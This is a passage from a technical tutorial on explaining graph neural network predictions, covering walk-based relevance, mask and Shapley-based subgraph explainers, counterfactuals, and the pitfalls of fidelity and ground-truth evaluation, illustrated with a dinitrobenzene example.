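where $\lambda_{uv}$ is the normalised weight of the edge and $w_{jk}$ the learned weight from channel $j$ to channel $k$. Ordinary LRP would now add up everything that arrives at $u$ from different nodes. GNN-LRP keeps these amounts separate, and the score of the walk is the sum over the channels of its first node.

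Schnake and colleagues usually replace $w$ with the weights of the gamma rule, because the basic rule again amounts to gradient times input and gives noisy scores in deep networks.

#### What node scores leave out

Adding up the walks by their starting node gives 2 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, the same scores that gradient times input gives for node a's output. These totals suggest that b accounts for 4 of the 9. But deleting b lowers the output from 9 to 1, because c's value can no longer reach a. The walks that pass through b add up to 8, which is exactly this drop. (The match is exact only because the example is linear and has no normalisation.)

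Node totals also don't show the layer in which a message crossed an edge. The walks b → a → a and b → b → a both carry 2 from b to a, but the first crosses the edge in layer 1 and the second in layer 2.

Schnake and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to a GNN that classifies the sentiment of sentences, with words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. In a sentence with "didn't like", a model without message passing counted "like" as positive, but the GNN accounted for the negation. Averaging walk scores over the whole dataset also exposed the network's bias toward treating the name "lewis" as evidence of a good review.

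They also studied SchNet, a GNN that predicts molecular properties. Across 1,000 molecules, the average contribution of a bond to the predicted energy rose from single to double to triple bonds, although the network never received bond types as input. It must have inferred them from the atoms and the distances between them.

Scoring walks isn't always worth the extra work, because node scores are nearly as good when interactions add little to the prediction. In one test, Schnake and colleagues added atoms to an empty graph in the order that should raise SchNet's output fastest, and averaged the output over the steps. For energy, the average was 10.47 with walk scores, 10.39 with node scores and 8.00 with a random order. For the dipole moment, which may depend more on distant atoms, the averages were 1.09, 0.87 and 0.38.

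GNN-LRP can also explain a CNN by treating it as a graph whose nodes are image positions. For a photo that VGG-16 classified as "dumbbell", the walks showed that the network separately detected the dumbbell and the arm holding it, then combined them in its last block. A heat map of pixels would highlight both objects but would not show that the network combined them.

### Reducing the number of walks

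The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. For node a in the three-node path, there are 2 walks after one layer, 5 after two, 12 after three and 29 after four. The original GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for each walk. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) estimated that scoring every walk on a graph of 1,000 nodes with a four-layer network would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

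In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) compute the total relevance of a chosen subgraph without computing the individual walks. They use one backward pass and discard, at each layer, any relevance that leaves the subgraph. For the subgraph a–b in the example, the 9 splits into 3 and 6 as before. The next step discards the 3 that would go to c, which leaves 6, the sum of the four walks inside the subgraph. For a five-node subgraph and a seven-layer GIN, the method reduced the time from 142 seconds to about 0.01 seconds.

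Xiong and colleagues make the total stricter or looser by multiplying a walk's score by a factor between 0 and 1 for every visit to a node outside the subgraph. With a factor of 0.5, the walk from c adds 1.5 and the total is 7.5. The best factor varied with the task, so a report of subgraph scores should state the factor used.

The 2023 method searches for the most important walks without listing them all, by working backwards through the layers and keeping the best continuation for each node. The search is approximate because the best continuation can differ between a node's channels. Xiong and colleagues tested it on simulated epidemics in which they knew who had infected whom. The top five walks included the true chain of infection 94% of the time. On the 1,000-node graph, finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds, and finding the top 1,000 took 86 seconds.

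He et al. proposed a variant that doesn't average over channels. On a similar task, it recovered 99% of the true paths, compared with 91% for the earlier method, in about the same time. However, the comparison used gradients, which is equivalent to LRP with a gamma of zero. Xiong et al. had already reported that their own approximation is inaccurate in that setting.

He and colleagues describe their search as exact, but it can miss the best walk because it also keeps only one route from each node to the output. Suppose a node has two channels. The first holds 1.2, with 0.4 from each of three neighbours, and the second holds 1, all from one neighbour. One route doubles the first channel and ignores the second, and another doubles the second and ignores the first. The search keeps the first route because it carries 2.4 in total, compared with 2 for the other. But the best walk on the first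 route is worth only 0.8, while the other route has a walk worth 2.

### When learned masks follow edge gradients

GNNExplainer, a widely used explainer, also puts a gate on each edge, but adjusts the gates by gradient descent to preserve the prediction with few edges. He et al. examined how much this adds to the edge gradients. They proved that for a two-class network, an edge's best gate value is 1 if its gradient is positive at every gate value from 0 to 1, and 0 if its gradient is negative throughout. In these cases the mask depends only on the sign of the gradient, so it can't separate strong evidence from weak evidence, and it gives edges that count against the prediction the same score as irrelevant edges.

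On a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to a simple rule that gives 1 to edges with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest (cosine similarity 0.998). Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class and subtracting the second mask from the first recovered the negative evidence, and the result had a similarity of 0.974 to the ordinary edge gradients. On a four-layer network that predicts the distance to the nearest infected node, the similarity between the masks and the simple rule was still 0.85.

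He and colleagues then lowered each gate from 1 to 0 in small steps on real data to measure how often gradients keep their sign. The gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges in networks that label nodes, but for nearly all edges in networks that label whole graphs.

For a node classifier, edge gradients are worth computing before training a mask. They take one backward pass instead of the hundred or so steps that GNNExplainer typically uses, and they give the size and sign of each edge's effect. For a graph classifier, the gradient at full edge strength poorly predicts the effect of removing an edge, so using edge integrated gradients or actually removing the edge is safer.

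## Finding the subgraph that decides a GNN's prediction

Scores for single edges don't show which edges belong together. Subgraph explainers instead look for a set of nodes and edges. Depending on the method, this set must reproduce the prediction by itself, contain everything the network used, or change the prediction when removed.

A single molecule, 1,4-dinitrobenzene, can show the differences. It is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens) at each end. Without its hydrogens, it has 12 atoms and 12 bonds. Suppose a GNN predicts whether molecules cause mutations, as those with nitro groups on carbon rings often do. Its only message-passing layer keeps each atom's element, counts the oxygens bonded to that atom, subtracts 1 from the count and applies ReLU. The result is 1 for a nitrogen with both its oxygens and 0 for every other atom in this molecule.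 The readout sums these results, and the network outputs the sum, capped at 1, as the probability of "mutagenic". One intact nitro group therefore gives the same output as two, and a group that has lost either N–O bond adds nothing to the sum.

### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the small subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

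$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the class. The first term is constant because the trained network doesn't change. The method therefore minimises the second term, the network's uncertainty when it receives only the subgraph.

Taken literally, this objective has a flaw. With no bonds at all, the example network outputs 0, so it is completely certain of the wrong class. For users who want to know why the network predicted a particular class, GNNExplainer instead maximises the probability of that class, $y$. It also replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a gate $g_e$ between 0 and 1, which gradient descent can adjust:

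$$-\log P(y \mid g) + \lambda_1 \sum_e g_e + \lambda_2 \sum_e \big[-g_e \log g_e - (1-g_e)\log(1-g_e)\big]$$

The second term penalises large explanations. The third is the entropy of each gate, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. A similar mask selects node features. It replaces the features it masks out with values drawn from the data instead of zeros, because a feature that matters when its value is zero would otherwise look irrelevant.

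After 100 to 300 steps, the program picks the highest threshold that still leaves a subgraph of the size the user chose. It then keeps the connected piece containing the node being explained or, if the prediction is for a whole graph, the largest connected piece.

An explanation that works as a soft mask can fail after thresholding. Suppose the two N–O gates in each nitro group are 0.8 and 0.7. Each nitrogen computes 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, and the network still outputs 1. Keeping only the two highest gates leaves one bond in each group, and the output falls to 0. A user should always rerun the network on the final subgraph.

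In the best-known test, Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses", each a square with a roof, to a random graph of 300 nodes. They added some random edges and trained a GNN to label each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. They then measured how well the gates separated the edges of the house from the rest. Across this and three similar tasks, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives, which used gradients or attention weights. The largest gain, 43.0%, came on the hardest task, where the pattern was a 3×3 grid attached to a tree. Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to the size of the planted pattern, which nobody would know for a real-world graph.

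### Why the result depends on the random seed

GNNExplainer starts from random gate values, which can determine the explanation it returns. In dinitrobenzene, the two N–O bonds of either nitro group are enough for an output of 1, so the loss has two equally good solutions. Two runs can therefore return explanations that are both correct but have no bond in common. In *ZORRO*, Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) found that trained GNNs can also have several disjoint explanations for one prediction.

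Gradient descent can also get stuck in local minima of the loss, and it may stop too early. Ying and colleagues report using Adam, a common version of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 300 steps move it by about 0.3. Each gate is a sigmoid of its parameter, so this raises a gate from 0.5 to only about 0.57. With those settings, much of the final ranking could come from the starting values.

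In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran several explainers with five seeds each. On a dataset of mutagenic molecules, GNNExplainer found 59.4% of the edges in the known substructures, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points between seeds. These figures are averages over many molecules, so the explanation of a single molecule probably varies more.

It therefore makes sense to run GNNExplainer with at least five seeds and compare the selected edges. If the runs alternate between a few fixed sets, the network probably has redundant evidence. Scattered results suggest that the optimisation hasn't converged. Averaging the gates across runs is less informative. For dinitrobenzene, it would give each N–O bond a value of about 0.5, which identifies both nitro groups but doesn't show that either one is enough for the prediction.

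More seeds don't help when the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction is empty. This happens with benzene, because the example network outputs 0 ("not mutagenic") with or without the molecule's bonds. Funke and colleagues address this by filling the unselected part of the input with random values instead of zeros. Their method adds nodes and features to the explanation one at a time, favouring those that keep the prediction the same whatever the random values are.

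### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network, PGExplainer, that can produce masks for any number of graphs. For each edge, it takes the final states $z_i$ and $z_j$ of the two nodes, which the GNN has already computed, and returns a number:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i;\, z_j])$$

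To explain the label of a single node, the input also includes that node's state, because an edge can matter for one node and not for another. During training, each gate is a random draw:

$$g_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. When the temperature $\tau$ is low, nearly every sampled gate is close to 0 or 1, and the probability that it is close to 1 is $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$, or 88% for $\omega_{ij} = 2$. Since the formula is smooth, gradients can pass through it to the small network. Training keeps the GNN's predictions on the sampled graphs close to its original predictions and penalizes size and entropy, as in GNNExplainer.

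Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new graph in a single pass. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, but that figure excludes training time, so the gain depends on having many graphs to explain.

In dinitrobenzene, all four N–O bonds connect atoms with the same states, so PGExplainer's shared rule gives them the same score and selects both nitro groups or neither. It therefore can't show that one group would have been enough. In a real molecule from the mutagenicity data, PGExplainer also marked both nitro groups, whereas GNNExplainer marked the carbon rings and part of one group. Rings are equally common in harmless molecules, so they are unlikely to be the reason for the prediction.

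Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer scored up to 24.7% higher than GNNExplainer at recovering known patterns in graph classification. Other groups' results only partly support this. *NICE* compared the two on eight molecular tasks using AUC, the chance that an edge in the known substructure scores higher than one outside it. PGExplainer led by 15 to 19 points on four of the tasks, but by only 0.6 to 6.3 points on the other four, which came from a newer and harder benchmark. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, measured fidelity, which is based on the GNN's output rather than known substructures. GNNExplainer did better in 14 of 20 combinations of dataset and network. PGExplainer's masks may therefore look more plausible to a chemist without being more faithful to the GNN.

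### GraphMask

GraphMask also trains one small network for many graphs, but it gives every message in every layer a separate gate. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, compute the gate from the states of the two nodes and the message between them. The gates can be exactly 0, which a sigmoid never is. A learned vector $b$ takes the place of a dropped message:

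$$\tilde{m}_{uv} = z_{uv}\, m_{uv} + (1 - z_{uv})\, b$$

Schlichtkrull and colleagues replace dropped messages because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most messages disappear. Some messages may matter only because they keep the total at its usual size. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the change in the output below a set limit.

In the example, GraphMask should keep the four messages from oxygen to nitrogen and drop those in the opposite direction, if its training data include molecules with a single nitro group. Each gate depends only on local information, so it can't close just because the ring has another nitro group at its far end.

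Searching separately for each graph leads to what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias, where the search finds a small set of edges that would have produced the prediction, even if the network used many more. They tested this on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges. The GNN had to predict whether one given colour was more common than another, so it needed to count every edge of both colours.

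| Method | Selected edges that were correct | Correct edges that the method selected |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask | 98.8% | 100% |

GNNExplainer tended to keep a single edge of the winning colour. One red edge and no blue ones is enough for "more red than blue", so the method found a minimal sufficient subgraph, but that subgraph doesn't show how the network reached its answer.

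The same bias appeared in a three-layer GNN that answers questions using several documents. GraphMask dropped 73% of the messages while lowering accuracy by 0.4%, and over half of the messages it kept were in the first layer. GNNExplainer assigned that layer only 4.3% of its total score. Removing the first layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer, which supports GraphMask's attribution.

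Results still vary somewhat with the seed. Across five seeds, the agreement between gates was 0.65 for this model and 0.74 and 0.79 for two others, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also helps to inspect the learned vector $b$, because if it resembles a typical message, a closed gate means only that the network doesn't need this particular message. The network might still need some message there.

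### SubgraphX and Shapley values

The mask methods above score edges separately and then assemble a subgraph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) searches connected subgraphs directly and scores each one with a Shapley value.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the players join in random order. A player's value is the average amount by which the total rises when that player joins:

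$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of all players, $S$ is the set already present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those players come before $i$. In the path a–b–c from the first section, where the nodes hold 1, 2 and 3 and a sum readout gives 34 after two layers, the calculation for node b is:

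| Already present | Output without b | Output with b | Rise | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| a | 1 | 12 | 11 | 1/6 |
| c | 3 | 20 | 17 | 1/6 |
| a and c | 4 | 34 | 30 | 1/3 |

The weighted average for b is 15.3. Nodes a and c get 6.8 and 11.8, and the three values add up to 34 before rounding. Deleting b from the full graph lowers the output by 30, but that figure gives b full credit for everything that passes through it. The Shapley value divides that credit between b and the nodes at either end.

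SubgraphX computes a Shapley value for a candidate subgraph, treating it as one player and every other node as a separate player. In dinitrobenzene, adding one nitro group raises the output by 1 unless all three atoms of the other group are already present. The carbons never change the output, so they can be left out of the calculation. This leaves four players: the candidate group and the three atoms of the other group. The candidate joins last in a quarter of the possible orders and adds 1 in the rest, so its value is ¾.

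The search starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time until the subgraph is small enough. To decide which node to remove, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. Each possible removal $a$ gets the score

$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} C(a')}}{1 + C(a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average value of the final subgraphs reached through that removal so far, $R$ is the Shapley value of the subgraph it leaves, and $C$ counts how often the search has tried it. Suppose the search has passed this point nine times, with $\lambda = 1$ and $R = 0.5$. The second term is 1.5 for a removal it has never tried and 0.25 for one it has tried five times. Early rounds therefore explore, while later ones return to the removals that have led to good subgraphs.

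With a limit of three atoms, SubgraphX would return one of the two nitro groups. It returns only connected subgraphs, and the smallest one that contains both groups must include carbons between them, which brings it to 10 of the 12 atoms.

Computing exact Shapley values takes too many runs on most graphs, so Yuan and colleagues use two shortcuts. They sample the sets $S$ at random, and they only include players within $L$ steps of the candidate, where $L$ is the number of layers, because messages can't travel further. But distant parts of a graph can still interact in the readout. The example network has one layer, so the second shortcut always excludes the far nitro group from the players. This raises the near group's value from ¾ to 1 and hides the redundancy.

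Even with sampling, the method needs a lot of computation. Eight of the 12 atoms can be removed first without splitting the molecule. With 100 samples for each candidate and two runs for each sample, that first step takes 1,600 runs, while GNNExplainer needs at most 300 steps in total. Yuan and colleagues describe the running time as reasonable but don't define the term. Mahlau, Berg and Kayser, who reimplemented the method in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, took it to mean at most ten times slower than GNNExplainer. Staying within that limit would require processing many candidates in parallel or using far fewer samples.

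### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the graph that gives a different prediction. This is not the same as the smallest part that preserves the prediction, as the example network shows:

| Molecule | Smallest set of bonds that preserves the prediction | Smallest deletion that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| One nitro group | Both N–O bonds | Either N–O bond |
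| Two nitro groups | Both N–O bonds of either group | One N–O bond from each group |
| No nitro group | None | No deletion works |

The middle column shows what evidence would have been enough for the prediction. A chemist who wants to make the molecule safe needs the last column, because removing one nitro group from dinitrobenzene leaves the other in place and does not change the prediction.

CF-GNNExplainer (Lucic et al., 2022) resembles GNNExplainer with the goal reversed. It learns a mask that deletes as few edges as possible while lowering the probability of the original class until the prediction changes.

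Deletions can't explain every prediction. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and exactly three connections. Deleting edges takes her further from approval, but adding one connection would get her approved.

The difficulty with additions is that there are so many of them. The loan graph has 1,000 nodes and 3,950 edges, which leaves nearly half a million possible new ones. ATEX-CF takes its candidates from an adversarial attack, a method designed to fool a GNN by adding a few well-chosen edges. It then works as follows:

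1. Each candidate gets a number between −1 and 1. Above 0.5 the method adds the edge, and below −0.5 it deletes it.
2. Only the largest changes count, up to a limit that is normally five.
3. The loss penalises the number of changes, large shifts in a node's degree, and large shifts in how densely its neighbours are linked.
4. Once the prediction has changed, the method undoes the least important edits one by one for as long as the new prediction holds.

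On a citation network, ATEX-CF changed 70% of predictions, with an average of 1.78 edits. When Zhang and colleagues penalized additions so heavily that the method couldn't use them, the share fell to 42%. A failed search doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists, since the method only searches its own candidates.

An edge from an adversarial attack may also reveal a weakness in the GNN rather than a sensible reason for the prediction. The penalties only partly prevent this. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that an old paper can't cite a newer one, but a penalty on degree and clustering wouldn't detect such a citation. Someone who knows the data needs to check every added edge.

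### Masks that weaken every message

All soft-mask methods multiply messages by numbers below 1. *NICE* argues that this distorts the prediction even when the mask is right. A gate of 0.5 halves a message, so a signal that crosses such edges in three successive layers arrives at about an eighth of its normal strength. The output may then change because the signals are weak rather than because the network lacks information.

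The proposed repair is to mix each message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{g}\,m + \sqrt{1-g}\,\epsilon$$

The random vector is on average at right angles to the message, so the expected squared length is $g|m|^2 + (1-g)|m|^2 = |m|^2$ for any gate value $g$. NICE learns gates that keep the prediction stable under this noise, then scores each edge by integrating gradients from pure noise up to the learned gates.

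The noise keeps the network closer to its normal state. On a ring-counting task, masking everything outside the known substructure lowered the prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.02 for noise. But noise lowered it by only 0.04 even when the researchers kept random edges instead of the correct ones. On a second ring task, noise lowered the prediction by 0.14 with the correct edges kept and by 0.13 with random edges kept. A disturbance that hardly affects the output provides little information about which edges matter. Even so, NICE's final scores matched the known substructures better than those of all nine other methods on all eight tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much of that lead comes from the noise and how much from the scoring step.

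### Edges that matter only together

Deleting one edge at a time, like covering an image with a small patch, misses parts that can replace each other. Chen and colleagues' SeeExplainer therefore first divides the graph into groups of neighbouring nodes. It starts with about $\sqrt{n}$ groups around the best-connected of the $n$ nodes and splits them further where that gives a higher ratio of edges to nodes. It then deletes each group, and each edge between groups, and keeps those whose deletion lowers the logit by more than deleting a single edge does on average. It trains no mask, so its result doesn't depend on a random seed.

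SeeExplainer had the highest average fidelity on all ten datasets with both types of GNN, often by a wide margin. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the other methods had to produce explanations of preset sizes, whereas SeeExplainer selected the size itself. It is usually easier to preserve the prediction with a larger explanation.

Grouping neighbours also helps only when the edges that can replace each other are close together. In dinitrobenzene, deleting any single bond leaves the output at 1, so the average drop is 0. The two nitro groups are too far apart to be grouped together, and deleting either one also changes nothing. No part of the molecule exceeds the threshold, so SeeExplainer returns an empty explanation. An exact Shapley value avoids this because it also measures what each nitro group adds when the other is missing.

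## Testing a GNN explanation and choosing a method

The usual test of an explanation subgraph is to remove part of the graph and run the network again. Removing the explanation should change the prediction, and removing everything else should not.

### Fid+, Fid- and the characterization score

Let $p(G)$ be the probability of the predicted class on the full graph $G$, $p(G \setminus S)$ its probability without the explanation $S$, and $p(S)$ its probability on the explanation alone. Fidelity consists of two numbers:

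$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = |p(G) - p(G \setminus S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = |p(G) - p(S)|$$

A high Fid+ means that the prediction depends on the explanation, and a low Fid- means that the explanation is enough to reproduce the prediction. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, combined the two in the characterization score. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the version with equal weights, which is the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-:

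$$\frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Fid}_+ \cdot (1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-)}{\mathrm{Fid}_+ + (1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-)}$$

Suppose the probability is 0.9 on the full graph, 0.3 without the explanation and 0.8 with the explanation alone. Then Fid+ is 0.6, Fid- is 0.1, and the score is 2 · 0.6 · 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72.

The characterization score is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of its two values. In the dinitrobenzene example from the previous section, an explanation that contains one nitro group has a perfect Fid- of 0. Its Fid+ is also 0, because the other group keeps the output at 1, so the score is 0. An explanation that contains all four N–O bonds scores 1, but so does the whole molecule. The score therefore means little without the explanation's size, which most papers report as sparsity, the share of edges left out.

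Even comparing explanations at equal sparsity can be unfair. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* that dropping half the edges may not change the prediction for a node with many neighbours but can change it for a node with few.

Papers also define fidelity differently. Some count only whether the predicted class changes. In a two-class version of the example, removing the explanation lowers the class's probability to 0.3, which changes the prediction, while keeping only the explanation gives 0.8, which does not. Fid+ is therefore 1, Fid- is 0, and the score rises from 0.72 to 1. Other papers keep the sign of the difference, or use the probability of the true class instead of the predicted one. Fidelity scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same definition.

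### When the planted pattern is the wrong answer

Many papers measure how well an explanation matches a pattern planted in the data, such as the five-node houses in the best-known test of GNNExplainer. This comparison assumes the network uses the whole pattern. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer objected to such comparisons in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021).

Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues tested the house task with a three-layer GCN (*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, 2021). For the middle nodes of a house, the network nearly always predicted the correct label from just the triangle at the top or just the square below it, as it did from the whole house. Scoring against the whole house would therefore penalize an explainer that returned only the triangle, although the network didn't need the other edges. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend first running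 the trained network on several candidate patterns, then using the best one as the reference.

AUC, the usual measure of agreement, also overstates how well an explanation matches the pattern, because most edges lie outside it. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, six of them in the house, and an explainer ranks 12 other edges above all six. The AUC is 0.99, but none of the six highest-ranked edges is in the house. For the middle nodes, GNNExplainer had an AUC of 0.98, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the top edges are correct, was only 0.51.

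A simpler method can also score best on planted patterns without explaining the GNN. *GraphFramEx* found that personalised PageRank did best on synthetic data, although it never runs the GNN. It ranks edges by their importance to a random walk that keeps restarting at the target node. A good score on such data may therefore just mean that the explainer favours edges near the target. On ten real datasets, the plain gradient had the highest average characterization score.

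### Graphs unlike the training data

Fidelity can be measured without a planted pattern, but the cut graphs may be unlike the graphs the network was trained on. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) tested a GNN that classifies molecules as toxic or harmless. When they fed it only the fragments that make molecules toxic, its internal representations of the fragments were closer to those of harmless molecules than to those of toxic ones. A correct explanation can therefore have a poor Fid-.

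They also scored a deliberately wrong explainer, which ranks the edges of the known pattern last. On graphs made from handwritten digits, this explainer had the best fidelity of all the methods tested. On another dataset, random edge scores came first.

GInX-Eval deals with this by adapting the network to the cut graphs, much as ROAR does for images:

1. Remove the top 10% of an explainer's edges from every training and test graph.
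2. Fine-tune the trained GNN on the cut training graphs.
3. Measure its accuracy on the cut test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

On graphs that contain either a house or a grid, removing the edges chosen by the wrong explainer lowered the accuracy of the original network but not that of the fine-tuned one. Removing the true pattern lowered the accuracy of both. So fine-tuning separated the drop in accuracy caused by lost information from the drop caused by an unfamiliar graph.

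In this test, GNNExplainer did better than gradient methods and occlusion, which did no better than random on most datasets. However, on every dataset except one, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the true explanation, so the test can't rank explainers reliably. One reason is that many edges can be redundant. On a set of mutagenic molecules, accuracy was still 85% after half the edges were deleted at random. Also, as with ROAR, the fine-tuned network may use edges that the original ignored.

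Robust fidelity keeps the original network and removes fewer edges at a time. It deletes each edge in the explanation with a fixed probability, such as 0.3, rather than removing the whole explanation, and averages the change in the output over many random draws. The robust version of Fid- likewise deletes only a random part of the edges outside the explanation.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tested the ordinary and robust fidelity scores by gradually damaging explanations known to be correct. On one synthetic dataset, ordinary Fid+ was highest when half the correct edges were missing. The robust score fell steadily as the damage increased.

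### Scores that disagree with each other

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that neither version of Fid+ penalises irrelevant edges in an explanation. For example, if a one-layer GNN labels the first node of a long chain, only the first edge can affect the label. An explanation containing just that edge has the same Fid+ as one containing the entire chain, because removing either explanation deletes the first edge. The robust version also scores them equally, because the first edge has a 30% chance of deletion however many other edges the explanation contains.

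Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges. Deleting one edge always removes the relevant edge from the short explanation, but does so only one time in ten when the explanation also has nine irrelevant edges. They compared the scores on explanations from a self-explaining GNN, first keeping the top 30% of edges and then the top 90%. On a scale of 0 to 100, Robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21, while the fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34.

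More generally, they showed that an explanation can be almost perfectly faithful under one set of allowed changes and completely unfaithful under another. They warn that a bank could choose settings that make its explanations of loan decisions look better than they are. An explanation can even score well on common metrics without explaining anything.

Perfect faithfulness isn't a sensible goal for most GNNs either. Azzolin and colleagues proved that if different neighbourhoods always lead to different node states, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's label is the node's entire receptive field, and the only one for a whole-graph prediction is the whole graph. These explanations don't depend on what the network has learned, so a useful explanation has to give up some faithfulness to be small.

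Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, test explanations by training new GNNs with a penalty for sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation. They then measure the new networks' accuracy on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. Explanations that identify the real cause of a label should help the new networks generalise. This test is useful to a chemist who wants to learn about molecules, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. If the original network relies on a spurious cue, a faithful explanation will identify that cue and should therefore get a low score.

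### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

To remove an edge, a fidelity test can either delete it, as a gate placed before normalisation or attention does, or block its message, as a gate on the finished message does.

Suppose a node receives the messages 6, 3 and 3 and takes their mean, which is 4. Deleting the edge that carries the 6 leaves two messages, with a mean of 3. Silencing the edge sets its message to 0, so the node averages 0, 3 and 3 and gets 2. If the node sums its messages instead, both changes give 6.

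In November 2026, Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the explainer and the evaluator remove edges in the same way. They used edge integrated gradients to rank each graph's edges twice, once with each kind of gate, and then tested both rankings with both kinds of gate. Each test removed the top 10% to 50% of edges in steps and measured the area under the logit-drop curve.

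The study covered nine datasets for classifying whole graphs, four synthetic and five real, and three architectures: GIN, GCN and GATv2, a revised version of GAT. For each combination of dataset and architecture, the study trained 40 networks (ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers) and explained up to 50 test graphs per network.

GIN served as a control, since deletion and silencing give the same output there. In all nine GIN cases the results agreed to within 0.00001. This makes it unlikely that differences in the other architectures come from a bug. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded one dataset from the main analysis because its networks gave nearly the same answer for every molecule. That left 11 GCN and GATv2 cases, of which these are four:

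| Dataset and architecture | Lead of the deletion ranking when edges are deleted | Lead of the silencing ranking when messages are silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Distance between two houses, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| House or cycle, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

If the two leads add up to more than zero, rankings do relatively better when the test matches the way they were built. The sum was positive in 10 of the 11 cases. In nine of those, each ranking also did better than the other on its own test, as in the first two rows. In the tenth, shown in the third row, the silencing ranking did better on both tests, but by much more when the test silenced messages. The exception, in the last row, has a sum of −0.26 with a confidence interval that includes zero, and the sign changed with the depth of the network.

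So an explainer can do worse in a comparison only because the evaluator removes edges differently. The result also depends on which output is measured and which unit is removed. Nine cases had a positive sum when the output was the logit's margin over the other classes instead of the logit itself. The main tests removed the two directions of an undirected edge separately. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both together, all 11 cases had a positive sum and each ranking did best on its own test.

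They repeated the comparison with GNNExplainer, whose standard implementation in the PyTorch Geometric library puts the gate on the finished message. The same ranking scored differently under deletion and silencing in seven of the 11 cases. But when they also trained a mask that imitates deletion, each mask outscored the other on its own test in only four cases. Noise may explain this. Restarts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, and in a separate trial there was no sign that the ranking had settled even after 1,600 steps, compared with the usual 100 to 300.

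Deleting edges can produce impossible molecules, and silencing them can produce internal states that never occurred in training, so neither method is correct in general. A larger drop in the logit also doesn't make an explanation better. The GATv2 results come from only three molecular datasets and may not hold elsewhere.

### The July 2026 benchmark

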